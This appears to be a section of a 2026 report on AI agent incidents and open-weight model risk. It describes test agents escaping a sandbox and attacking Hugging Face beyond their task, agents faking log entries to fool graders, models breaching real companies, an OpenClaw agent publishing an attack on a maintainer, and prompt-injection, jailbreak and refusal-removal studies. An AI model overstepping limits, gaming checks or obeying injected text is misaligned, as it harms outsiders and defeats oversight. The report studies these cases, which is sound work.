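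The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. Agents built on the model went through the attack log and worked out what had happened and which credentials the intruder had touched. Hugging Face estimated that this took hours instead of days. Running the model in-house also avoided sending the attack data and stolen credentials outside the company.

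Fortune (2026) reported on July 20 that this part of the disclosure had received more attention than the attack. Because the attacker was still unknown, readers could easily see the episode as a contest between restrictive American models and a helpful Chinese one. A week later, after OpenAI admitted its role, Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to develop open security tools. Platformer traced the alliance to frustration over Hugging Face's experience, but considered it mostly a lobbying effort.

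Hugging Face drew a more limited conclusion, advising other defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own hardware before an attack. It added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

A provider can vet defenders in advance and relax its safeguards for them, so that it doesn't block their requests. OpenAI did this for Hugging Face after the breach, through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. Confidentiality remains a problem, because the defender still has to send its logs to another company, which in this case could have been the one whose agents carried out the attack. An open-weight model therefore has an advantage for this kind of work, at least for organisations that can afford to run one. The breach provides no evidence on how much the same model would help an attacker, because the attacking agents did not use open weights.

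### Did OpenAI lose control?

People who accept the same facts about the breach still disagree about what kind of failure it was. Some of the investigators see it as an early case of AI escaping human control. In Infobae's *Esto es realmente grave* (2026), an essay first published in the New York Times, Greenblatt said the model definitely knew it was not supposed to hack Hugging Face. Cotra said in the same essay that she worried about people losing power to such systems, and perhaps losing control altogether. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot".

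The agents' written reasoning supports Greenblatt on this point. Their instructions allowed them to use only the specified flaw, and many noted that attacking an outside company was beyond the task. One agent hesitated for that reason, then went ahead after another posted "GO" on the message board and set a deadline. A few refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". But of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90% joined in.

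Loss of control, as defined earlier, also requires that the people running a system cannot promptly stop it, and it is less clear that this condition was met. OpenAI failed to stop the attack because it did not know about it. After the alert of July 19, its staff began shutting down the test. By July 23 they had reported that all work with that family of models had stopped, though they found one more copy running on July 29. Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) adds that the weights never left OpenAI's computers, so the agents always depended on machines that OpenAI could switch off.

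The breach fits the definition if "cannot" includes not knowing that anything needs stopping. It is much less serious than the case Bengio and colleagues have in mind, where people have no clear way to regain control. The difference matters for the AI Kill Switch Act, whose co-author cited the year's breaches in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). OpenAI could already stop its agents, so an earlier warning would have helped it more than another way to stop them.

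Many security engineers blamed OpenAI's precautions. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) quoted Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits, who called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Klonick, a law professor, argued that OpenAI had presented its own mistake as proof of how powerful its models were. She thought this would lead Congress to regulate runaway machines when it should require incident reports, independent audits of testing and liability for harm to outsiders.

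OpenAI's technical report, published a month after her article, supports much of this criticism. The company had missed or played down warnings in May, June and early July, and it had restarted the tests without understanding what the agents had been doing. But Klonick's claim that "someone left the door open" goes too far, because the agents got out by finding flaws that the maker of the package service did not know about. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist who used to work at Meta, told Scientific American that OpenAI's way of testing had been normal for years. He said the models had become more capable, so a sandbox that was good enough for earlier models could no longer contain them.

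Others object to any suggestion that the agents rebelled. Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety engineer quoted by Common Dreams, rejected the terms "rogue" and "loss of control" for a system that was carrying out an assigned task. Moody (2026) argued in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that such words attribute human qualities to software and obscure the important issues. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition but still describes AI agents as dangerous.

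They are right that nothing in the published record shows the agents pursuing an aim unconnected to the test. OpenAI's review of its training runs also helps explain the agents' methods. In one run, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating became more common as training went on.

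So the agents did what training had rewarded, which differed from what OpenAI had told them to do. The "directed" reading treats the two as the same. A developer that accidentally rewards cheating is responsible for the result, and has also made a system that will not reliably follow its instructions. Casey Newton similarly argues in Platformer that AI companies can be responsible for their models' behaviour without fully controlling it.

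Poor containment let the agents reach the internet, and poor training helps explain why they attacked a company once they got there. There is also strong evidence that the experimental setting was a major source of the danger, though it comes from OpenAI alone. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that using the harness and instructions from its commercial products could make the models more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. That reduction is less reassuring at the scale of the July tests, because OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and a single agent's request for help had been enough to start the message board.

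### What the outside investigators could check

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices, without payment from the company. They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to examine about the agents' behaviour in the period up to July 13. They did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, how well the safeguards worked or how OpenAI had handled the warnings. The later breach of OpenAI's own research systems was also outside their remit.

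OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues stated that they had noted every redaction important to their conclusions. One of these covered how OpenAI had trained and used the research model, information that any explanation of the model's behaviour would have to start with. They also could not run the model themselves.

OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, and 1.2 million entries from the message board, which was far too much to read by hand. The investigators gave much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They caught these agents making mistakes and noticed that Sol often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. They saw no case of Sol lying to them, but said they might not have detected it.

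This weakens some findings more than others. The investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that sent them, and concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The number of agents involved is therefore fairly reliable, although many transcripts had gaps and together they captured only a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The investigators' account of what the agents were trying to achieve depends more on passages that Sol picked out and summarised.

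The two August reports also seem to differ on how far agents tampered with the records of their own actions. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it saw had affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts they received, all apparently small trials. In the cases they saw, the agents reasoned about fooling the automated grader, not about hiding from people. The accounts are compatible if OpenAI's monitors read a different copy of the records, but outsiders cannot confirm that they do.

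The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* stresses that this was never meant to be a full investigation of causes. METR wants independent researchers to be able to run the models involved, search the training data and interview staff for such an investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Nobody outside OpenAI has reported having that access, so the explanation that training rewarded the behaviour still depends on the company's own account. Platformer noted that US law did not require OpenAI to publish as much detail as it did. California's lawsuit over the breach, filed in November, may reveal more.

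### Breaches in other developers' tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own cybersecurity tests for similar behaviour. *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company reviewed more than 141,000 runs and found that three of its models, Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model, had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Each model was doing a "capture the flag" exercise, a practice hacking task, run with the testing company Irregular.

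The Claude tests were connected to the internet by mistake, after a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, so the models did not have to defeat a sandbox to get online. The title of Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026) misleadingly suggests an escape like the one at OpenAI. Checking the connection before the test would have prevented these breaches, whereas preventing the one at OpenAI would have required finding flaws that nobody yet knew about, or keeping the shared service out of the agents' reach.

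The models behaved differently from one another once they were online. IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* reports that Opus 4.7 reached a database of real company records and continued after recognising that the system was real. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded in the hour it was available. The internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was genuine. The tasks and models differed, so this is not a controlled comparison. Still, an open connection does not make a breach inevitable. Developers can work on how a model responds to finding itself outside the test, separately from their work on the sandbox.

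Meta disclosed a similar case on August 5. Irregular had misconfigured a test, which gave a Meta model internet access, and the model exploited a flaw in another organisation's service, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The model was Muse Spark 1.1, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026). OpenAI later reported that its models had also got online through a misconfigured test at Irregular. By October, Google had confirmed that Gemini broke into three companies during an Irregular test in May, as Willison (2026) noted on his blog.

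Some of these breaches happened before the one at Hugging Face. Anthropic's earliest was in April, and two of the three organisations affected noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. The Hugging Face breach became public first partly because the company detected it.

In August, some agents in AISI's own tests also went beyond their instructions, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so they had no need to escape. Impossible tasks made the trouble at OpenAI worse, but some of AISI's agents overstepped even on tasks they could have completed as intended.

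METR was already collecting cases of agents acting against their users' intentions before the breach. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44, of which 18 come from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents and two from anonymous companies. Most are much less serious than an attack on another company, and many involve an agent cheating on a task or concealing how it did so.

The number cannot show how often agents misbehave or which developer's agents are worst. METR picked only the most interesting cases from its own tests, in which it found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. Anthropic's models account for 21 of the 24 public cases largely because Anthropic described so many incidents in its own safety documents. A company that published nothing would appear only through METR's tests or an anonymous report.

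The catalogue shows that deliberate overreach was a known problem before July. METR judged that 25 of the 44 cases also involved deception, but that no agent had effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence. It concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every case if the developer had been running it.

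## Agents run by hobbyists on OpenClaw and Moltbook

People who run agents at home have no security team to do that kind of monitoring. Since late 2025, many of them have used OpenClaw, a free harness that connects a model to its user's files, accounts and messages. In early 2026 they sent their agents to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where some prominent observers thought the agents were starting to organise themselves. Humans were probably responsible for much of the activity that caused the excitement. The better-documented harms came from agents with too many permissions and too little supervision.

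### What OpenClaw can reach

Peter Steinberger, a software developer, wrote the first version of OpenClaw as a weekend project in November 2025. He called it Clawd at first, renamed it Moltbot after Anthropic's lawyers asked him to reconsider, and then renamed it OpenClaw. Two months after the first version, Steinberger announced in *Introducing OpenClaw* that the project had more than 100,000 stars (a kind of bookmark) on the code-sharing site GitHub. By May 2026 it had passed 360,000, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). Stars measure interest better than use, but *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 220,000 installed copies.

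The owner writes to the agent through a chat app such as Telegram or Discord. The harness adds the agent's stored files, which hold its instructions, memory and a description of its personality, and sends everything to a model. OpenClaw's "heartbeat" also prompts the model, every 30 minutes by default, to check whether anything needs doing, so the agent can act when nobody has written to it. The agent can also rewrite its own files and install "skills", which are packages of instructions and code, so after a month it may behave differently from how the owner set it up.

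An OpenClaw agent on a personal computer can by default access every local file, password and service (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, *Agents of Chaos*, 2026). *MATRA* (2026), a security analysis, gives the example of a developer with a small online booking business who lets the agent answer customers' emails, run commands on his computer and query the live customer database. Each permission is convenient by itself, but together they let a stranger's email reach a program that holds the database password.

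This combination is dangerous because of prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that an agent will read. A model receives its owner's orders and a stranger's email as one stream of text, and Shapira and colleagues argue that it cannot reliably tell them apart. Better software would help only in part. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) analysed 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub reports about OpenClaw's security. It found problems in both the code and how people had set it up, and concluded that safe use takes several layers of protection.

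### Tests on live agents

For two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers tried to make six OpenClaw agents misbehave. Shapira and colleagues ran the agents on isolated virtual machines, a safer setup than many hobbyists use, but gave them email accounts and unrestricted use of those machines. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model.

One agent gave a stranger a list of 124 emails. The same agent promised a tester it would keep a secret, and wiped its own email setup to protect it. It reported that the secret was gone, but the message was still in the mailbox on the provider's site. Another agent refused to reveal a Social Security number, then passed on the whole email that contained it. Some failures involved no trickery. When asked to monitor a file, the first agent left two programs running with no instruction to stop.

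The agents also resisted some attacks, and one refused repeated requests to forge an email's sender. Shapira and colleagues wanted to find out which failures were possible, so their 11 cases cannot show how common such failures are. Both Claude and Kimi agents obeyed strangers, but they faced different tests, so the comparison between the models is weak.

Wang and colleagues measured how often an OpenClaw agent took harmful actions. They connected one OpenClaw installation to working email, payment and file systems and ran it on four closed models in turn. The tests covered 12 harmful outcomes, such as an improper refund or the loss of files. A test counted as a failure if the agent carried out the harmful action without first asking for confirmation or more information. They repeated the tests after tampering with the agent's memory, personality files or skills.

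| Model | Failures before tampering | Average after tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.0% | 67.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7% | 87.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7% | 76.7% |

The choice of model matters: after someone had altered the agent's files, Opus failed about half as often as Sonnet. But every model did much worse after the tampering than before it, and Wang and colleagues blame the agent's design. They tested only one harness, so they cannot say how much better another design would do.

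In trials of defences, a safety checklist that the agent follows before acting cut Sonnet's failures from 26.7% to 1.7% when nobody had tampered with anything, but attacks through installed skills still worked 63.8% of the time. Telling agents to guard their own files stopped most malicious changes but also most legitimate ones, so an owner who wants an agent that learns would have to give up much of that protection.

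### An open harness around a closed model

OpenClaw is open source, so anyone may read, copy and change the harness. The owner chooses the model separately and may pick a closed one. In the project's notes, OpenClaw's author wrote that any model would work but strongly recommended Claude Opus 4.6, partly because it resisted prompt injection better. If the model is closed, the website's slogan "Runs on your machine" is true only of the harness, which sends whatever the agent reads to the provider's servers.

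Press coverage sometimes confused agents with models. Roytburg (2026), in *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?*, described OpenClaw as a "model" that Steinberger had built in an hour. Steinberger had published no weights, and many of his users were paying customers of the big AI companies. But a reader of the article could conclude that Steinberger alone had produced a rival to Claude, and that limits on publishing weights would have stopped him.

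Those companies therefore keep some control. *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson*, a user's account on Hugging Face, says Anthropic bans customers who run OpenClaw on an ordinary subscription, so OpenClaw users have to pay for each use. The writer had spent more than $400 on Claude in a week. A price like that limits how long most hobbyists will leave an agent running.

An owner who uses an open-weight model still depends on a provider unless they run the weights on their own hardware. Shapira and colleagues used Kimi K2.5 through the servers of its developer, Moonshot AI. When a researcher asked about the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai, and again when asked about research on censorship in Chinese models, the answer broke off with an "unknown error".

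### Who could have stopped MJ Rathbun

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The agent then researched him and published a post of about 1,100 words attacking his character. The AI Incident Database includes Shambaugh's account of what followed, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

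The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work, and usually answered its questions with a few words such as "you respond, dont ask me". The agent's personality file included the line "Don't stand down", but nothing that told it to harm anyone. The operator ran the agent on a separate virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data but not Shambaugh.

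Several parties could have intervened:

- **The models' providers** could have refused requests or closed the operator's accounts. But the operator switched between models from several companies, so no provider saw everything the agent was doing.
- **OpenClaw's maintainers** could make the harness ask for approval before an agent publishes anything. They cannot force people to keep that setting, because anyone may change the code. Steinberger joined OpenAI that same month, and The Next Web's *Peter Steinberger joins OpenAI* reports that the project would continue under a foundation with OpenAI's support. Neither change gives OpenAI a way to switch off copies on other people's computers.
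- **The operator** could have read the post before it went out, or shut the agent down the same day. Instead the operator left it running for six more days.
- **GitHub**, where the agent did its work, could have suspended its account, though only after someone noticed the problem.

The operator had by far the most control, but Shambaugh could not be sure how the operator had used it. His own estimate was a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while posing as an AI. He pointed out that the agent had been active for 59 hours without a break, and that its long posts appeared too quickly for a person to have researched and written them. But the operator was anonymous and never released full logs.

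Shambaugh argues that the exact answer makes little difference, since personal attacks of this kind are now easy to produce either way. That is right for the person attacked, though the answer matters a good deal for prevention. A rule that the operator must approve each post would stop a careless operator's agent, but a malicious operator would approve the attack.

The case was also hard to record. The AI Incident Database (2026) names OpenClaw and Moltbook as the alleged developers, although OpenClaw was the harness and Moltbook was only a site the agent had visited. The database lists the language model as unknown, so nobody can tell which company's safeguards failed or whether the weights were open.

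A smaller case from August 2026 involved no hostility. Willison quoted an OpenClaw agent, running on Opus 4.6, that was trying to get its user into a gym class. The agent found that the booking site let it cancel other people's reservations, tried this on a stranger at the top of the waiting list, and reported that its user had moved from fourth place to third. Opus 4.6 was no longer Anthropic's best model by then, and a more capable model might have seen that the user would not want this. An ordinary access check on the booking site could also have prevented it.

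### How much of Moltbook people wrote

Moltbook opened on January 28, 2026. It resembles the discussion site Reddit, but only agents are supposed to post, while people watch. Within days it was receiving nearly 43,000 posts a day. Agents discussed whether they were conscious, founded a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism, wrote manifestos against humanity and appeared to be inventing a private language. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called it "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently. "Takeoff" is the idea that AI progress will suddenly accelerate beyond human control.

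The security firm Wiz soon found that anyone on the internet could read and change Moltbook's database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the site's 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each, and that the site had no way to check whether a poster was an AI. The database also contained every agent's login token and some private messages in which agents had shared passwords for other services. Moltbook fixed the flaws within hours of Wiz's first report.

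Wiz concluded that Moltbook was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". Wiz's figures show that the number of agents was inflated, but they don't show whether humans or agents wrote the posts, because someone who owns 88 agents may leave them all to post unattended.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to tell from the timing of posts whether agents were acting autonomously or being prompted by people. An agent that follows its heartbeat should visit the site at regular intervals, such as every four hours, whereas people prompt agents at irregular times. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between each account's posts by the average gap. An account whose gaps average four hours, with a standard deviation of one hour, scores 0.25. Li treated scores below 0.5 as signs of autonomy and scores above 1 as signs of human influence.

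Of 55,932 agents observed over two weeks, only 9,838 had posted often enough to classify. Li classified 15.3% of these as autonomous, 54.8% as under human influence and the rest as unclear. Li also looked for the first account to post on each of six viral themes, and none of the six started with a clearly autonomous agent.

The percentages are doubtful because "human influence" could mean either that a person typed the post or that they only told an agent to write something, and because irregular posting can have a technical cause. Shapira and colleagues found that OpenClaw's scheduled tasks often failed to run during the same weeks, which would make an unattended agent post irregularly, as if a person were prompting it.

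Li checked the method mainly against a 44-hour shutdown of the site, after which agents had to log in again. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, which Li attributes to people reconnecting their agents by hand. But Li also reports that accounts with regular timing rose from 9.2% of the total around the time of the shutdown to 47.9% over the first few days after it, and says this is because they didn't need reconnecting. Both figures may be correct, since they cover different periods, but the explanations contradict each other.

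The evidence that does not depend on timing is firmer. Li cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who traced several of the most widely shared screenshots to people's marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist. Agents wrote about "my human" because Moltbook's instructions suggested it. Four accounts produced about a third of all comments, nearly all of them on a single day. These findings are enough to reject the viral posts as evidence that agents were organising themselves, but not to measure how much humans were involved. *Let There Be Claws* (2026), an early study of the network, likewise concludes that public traces alone cannot show how much of the agents' behaviour was prompted and how much was autonomous.

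Some of the interaction was probably real, if shallow. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents and found that the agents responded to upvotes and adopted the norms of the communities they posted in, but rarely held a real conversation. Li found that only about 1% of the links between agents went both ways, compared with 20–30% in human social networks. The site also stayed active after the early excitement faded. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta acquired it in March, and *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) counts about 185,000 active agents over the site's first eight months.

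Reading such a forum could still change how an agent behaves, whoever wrote the posts. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a Shanghai AI Laboratory report. They let OpenClaw agents use Moltbook for 48 hours, and some rewrote their own personality files. The researchers then tried 30 prompt injections on agents running each of four open-weight models, before and after giving the agents one of the rewritten files.

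The agents became slightly safer. Successful attacks fell from 16 to 10 on the weakest model and from one to none on the strongest. With only 30 attempts per model, the smaller changes could easily be chance. Liu and colleagues did not test closed models. They also used a single rewritten file, so the result does not show how each agent would have changed by itself.

The researchers suggest that the improvement came from the forum's unusual content, because 34 of its 100 most popular posts were about staying safe. They attribute this to human interference. Different posts might have the opposite effect on agents. Shambaugh thought this could have happened to MJ Rathbun, which had spent time on Moltbook early on. Its operator did not know when the line "Don't stand down" had entered its personality file.

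## Published weights and the tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

In the summer of 2026, two Chinese companies released models that were better at hacking than any earlier open-weight models. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on June 16, about a month before Hugging Face used it to investigate the breach by OpenAI's agents. Moonshot AI opened Kimi K3 to customers on July 16 and said it would release the weights by July 27. US and British government testers found both models well behind the best closed ones. Whether that makes them safe to publish depends on what people could already do without them, and on how much more a determined user could do with the weights than the testers did.

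### What a developer gives up

Z.ai cannot withdraw and patch GLM-5.2 as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June. It also cannot see what people do with their copies, so it cannot spot patterns of abuse.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) detail these losses in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Z.ai itself wrote the framework with Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation. Trained refusals are the main safeguard that remains in published weights, and Tse and colleagues acknowledge that training on a small number of harmful examples can undo them. Users can also remove the hidden marks that identify text or images as AI-made.

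A closed provider can choose its customers, but a published model is available to everyone at once. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and organisations with resources like those of the model's developer. These groups can also use each other's work. Once a professional team has removed a model's refusals and published the result, an ordinary user only has to download it.

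The size of the newest models limits this somewhat. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its files take up about 1.56 terabytes. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, lists 64 or more AI chips for running it and thinks most people who have a copy can't run it themselves. They can still pay another company to host it. That company could monitor its customers, but a customer caught misusing the model can try a different host.

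Fine-tuning a model on harmless data sometimes weakens its refusals, so even well-meaning users can make it less safe by accident. A flaw in a popular open model spreads to every product built on it, and a fix helps only the products whose makers install it.

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. They may be right about how often agents get out of control, but agents are harder to stop when the weights are public. OpenAI could shut down every copy of the model that attacked Hugging Face, whereas each copy of GLM-5.2 has its own operator, so nobody can shut them all down.

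### What everyone else gains

Some safety research is impossible without a model's weights. Interpretability researchers, for example, study the calculations inside a model, which a chat service does not reveal. AISI uses open models for some of its work of this kind. Outside auditors can also use published weights to test a developer's claims about a model.

Published weights give businesses and public bodies control over their own systems. A hospital can run a model without sending patient records to another company, and nobody can change or withdraw the model once the hospital depends on it. Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 within hours of the US export order in June. That could not have happened to someone running GLM-5.2 on their own computers. Open models are also often cheaper. For cybersecurity tasks that both models always solved, AISI estimated the cost per task at $15.17 with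 Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2, based on the developers' advertised prices. AISI did not run GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's own service, so its actual costs may have differed.

Defenders also have reason to want open models because closed ones sometimes refuse to help them. Hugging Face's investigators ran into this in July. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes a similar experience, in which Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused a team's security requests. Fable 5's safeguards flagged a request to scan a program for flaws.

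People disagree about whether defenders gain more than attackers. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, calls this overstated. He points out in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both men have a point, and which argument holds may depend on the defender. Hugging Face had engineers who could set up a large model during an emergency, and most hospitals don't.

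### GLM-5.2 on the testers' own machines

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, a closed OpenAI model, and its cyber ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6.

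These comparisons come from item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for marking human exams. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each question a difficulty, δ. The model's chance of answering correctly is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so a model whose ability equals the difficulty of a question has a 50% chance. CAISI chose the values of θ and δ that best fitted the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks. "Similar overall ability" means that two models have about the same θ, and they may still do very differently on a particular test.

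GLM-5.2's scores varied a great deal, as this selection from CAISI's results shows:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (writing exploits for browser flaws) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive (practice hacking tasks) | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
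| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school competition mathematics) | 98.6% | 97.1% | 100% | 99.5% |

The last two rows are weak evidence that GLM-5.2 has caught up, because all four models score above 90% on those tests, which leaves little room for a better model to score higher. PortBench is harder, and its questions are private, so they are unlikely to be in anyone's training data. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on CAISI's own software test it did significantly worse than Opus 4.6, which is older than both.

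How readily GLM-5.2 refuses depends on how someone asks. CAISI gave it 30 hacking requests that clearly stated a malicious purpose. It refused most of them, even when CAISI added a published jailbreak. But it never refused in ten tasks that simply asked it to develop an exploit step by step. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the US models did.

SaferAI's results look harsher than CAISI's. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it. The hacking results are compatible with CAISI's if SaferAI's tasks, like CAISI's exploit tasks, did not state a malicious purpose. Refusals like those of Opus 4.7 can limit misuse, but they may also prevent security engineers from using the model for legitimate work.

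CAISI described its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, because it tested only prompts and did not try a version of the model with the trained refusals removed.

Removing safeguards may matter more as open models grow. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, by Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, compared models' dangerous abilities with and without their safeguards. It tested two older families of open models, ranging from half a billion to 405 billion parameters, and found that the difference widened with size, since a small model can give a criminal little help even when it refuses nothing.

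### Kimi K3 before its weights were public

UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23, four days before the date Moonshot had set for releasing the weights. The assessment covers two tests.

ExploitBench uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. The score is the share of 16 levels of access that the model reaches across all the flaws. The top level is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take control of the target.

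The other test was The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws exploited at the top level | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
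| Attempts that completed the network attack | – | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 for the two best |

The 76% figure comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The highest ExploitBench score in CAISI's earlier report was 57.2%, so either the leading models had improved by the joint test or the testers had changed how they ran the benchmark.

Kimi K3's average of 17 steps is close to the second-best model's 16 in April. It also completed the whole attack once, so someone with initial access to a small, badly defended network could use it to take over the rest. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* rightly warns that one success under those conditions does not show how reliably the model could attack a real company.

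Testing a hosted model has several drawbacks when the weights are about to come out:

- Testers cannot fine-tune the model or remove its refusals, so they cannot find out what an attacker with the weights could make of it.
- If the service blocks a request, testers may not know whether the model refused or a filter around it stepped in. Only a trained refusal would carry over to the downloaded weights.
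- The company may serve a different version from the one it later publishes.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, but the way the model was hosted limited which tests the institutes could run. Their estimate of its overall cyber ability therefore relied on ExploitBench alone and was less certain than their estimates for other models.

A comparison can be flawed even when the weights are available. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared the model on Moonshot's own service, which had a filter, with the published weights on another company's servers, which had none. The model also reasoned before answering on Moonshot's service but not on the other company's servers, so either the filter or the reasoning could explain any difference in its behavior.

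A test on downloaded weights supports the institutes' main conclusion. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve a challenge in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks. No publicly tested model had solved one by the end of 2025, and closed models began to do so in early 2026. Kimi K3 solved none of Irregular's hardest tests, which use real targets. Irregular thinks the model knows enough about security but is less reliable than the best closed models over a long attack.

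### Marginal risk

These tests measure ability, but the decision to publish a model's weights also depends on marginal risk, which is the chance of harm with the release minus the chance of harm without it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that hackers have a 2.0% chance of cutting off a city's water next year if a developer keeps its model's weights private, and a 2.6% chance if it publishes them. The marginal risk of publishing is the difference, 0.6 percentage points. This is a net figure, because attackers who use the model might add 0.8 points while engineers who use it to repair the water company's software might take away 0.2. If the engineers reduced the risk by more than the attackers increased it, the marginal risk would be negative.

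If a rival will publish an equally capable model in three months, whatever the first developer does, keeping the weights private would prevent the extra danger for only a quarter of the year. The marginal risk then falls to 0.15 points, assuming the danger is spread evenly over the year.

How much GLM-5.2 added depends heavily on whether it is compared with closed or open models. Closed models had matched its hacking ability since February 2026, but their providers could block requests and close accounts. Among open models, the previous leader in AISI's tests was DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, from February 2026. On those tasks, it moved the best open model forward by about three months of frontier progress.

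Nobody can turn that into a probability like the ones in the example, because doing so would require knowing how many people want to do harm, which models they choose, and what stops them now. When developers say that a release has low marginal risk, they usually mean that their model scores about the same as others on tests of ability.

### How many months behind?

One way to compare open-weight models with closed ones is to measure the lag between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that matches it. GLM-5.2 was released on June 16, 2026. CAISI matched its overall ability to a closed model from December 2025, a lag of about six months. For hacking, the matching model was released in February 2026, a lag of about four months.

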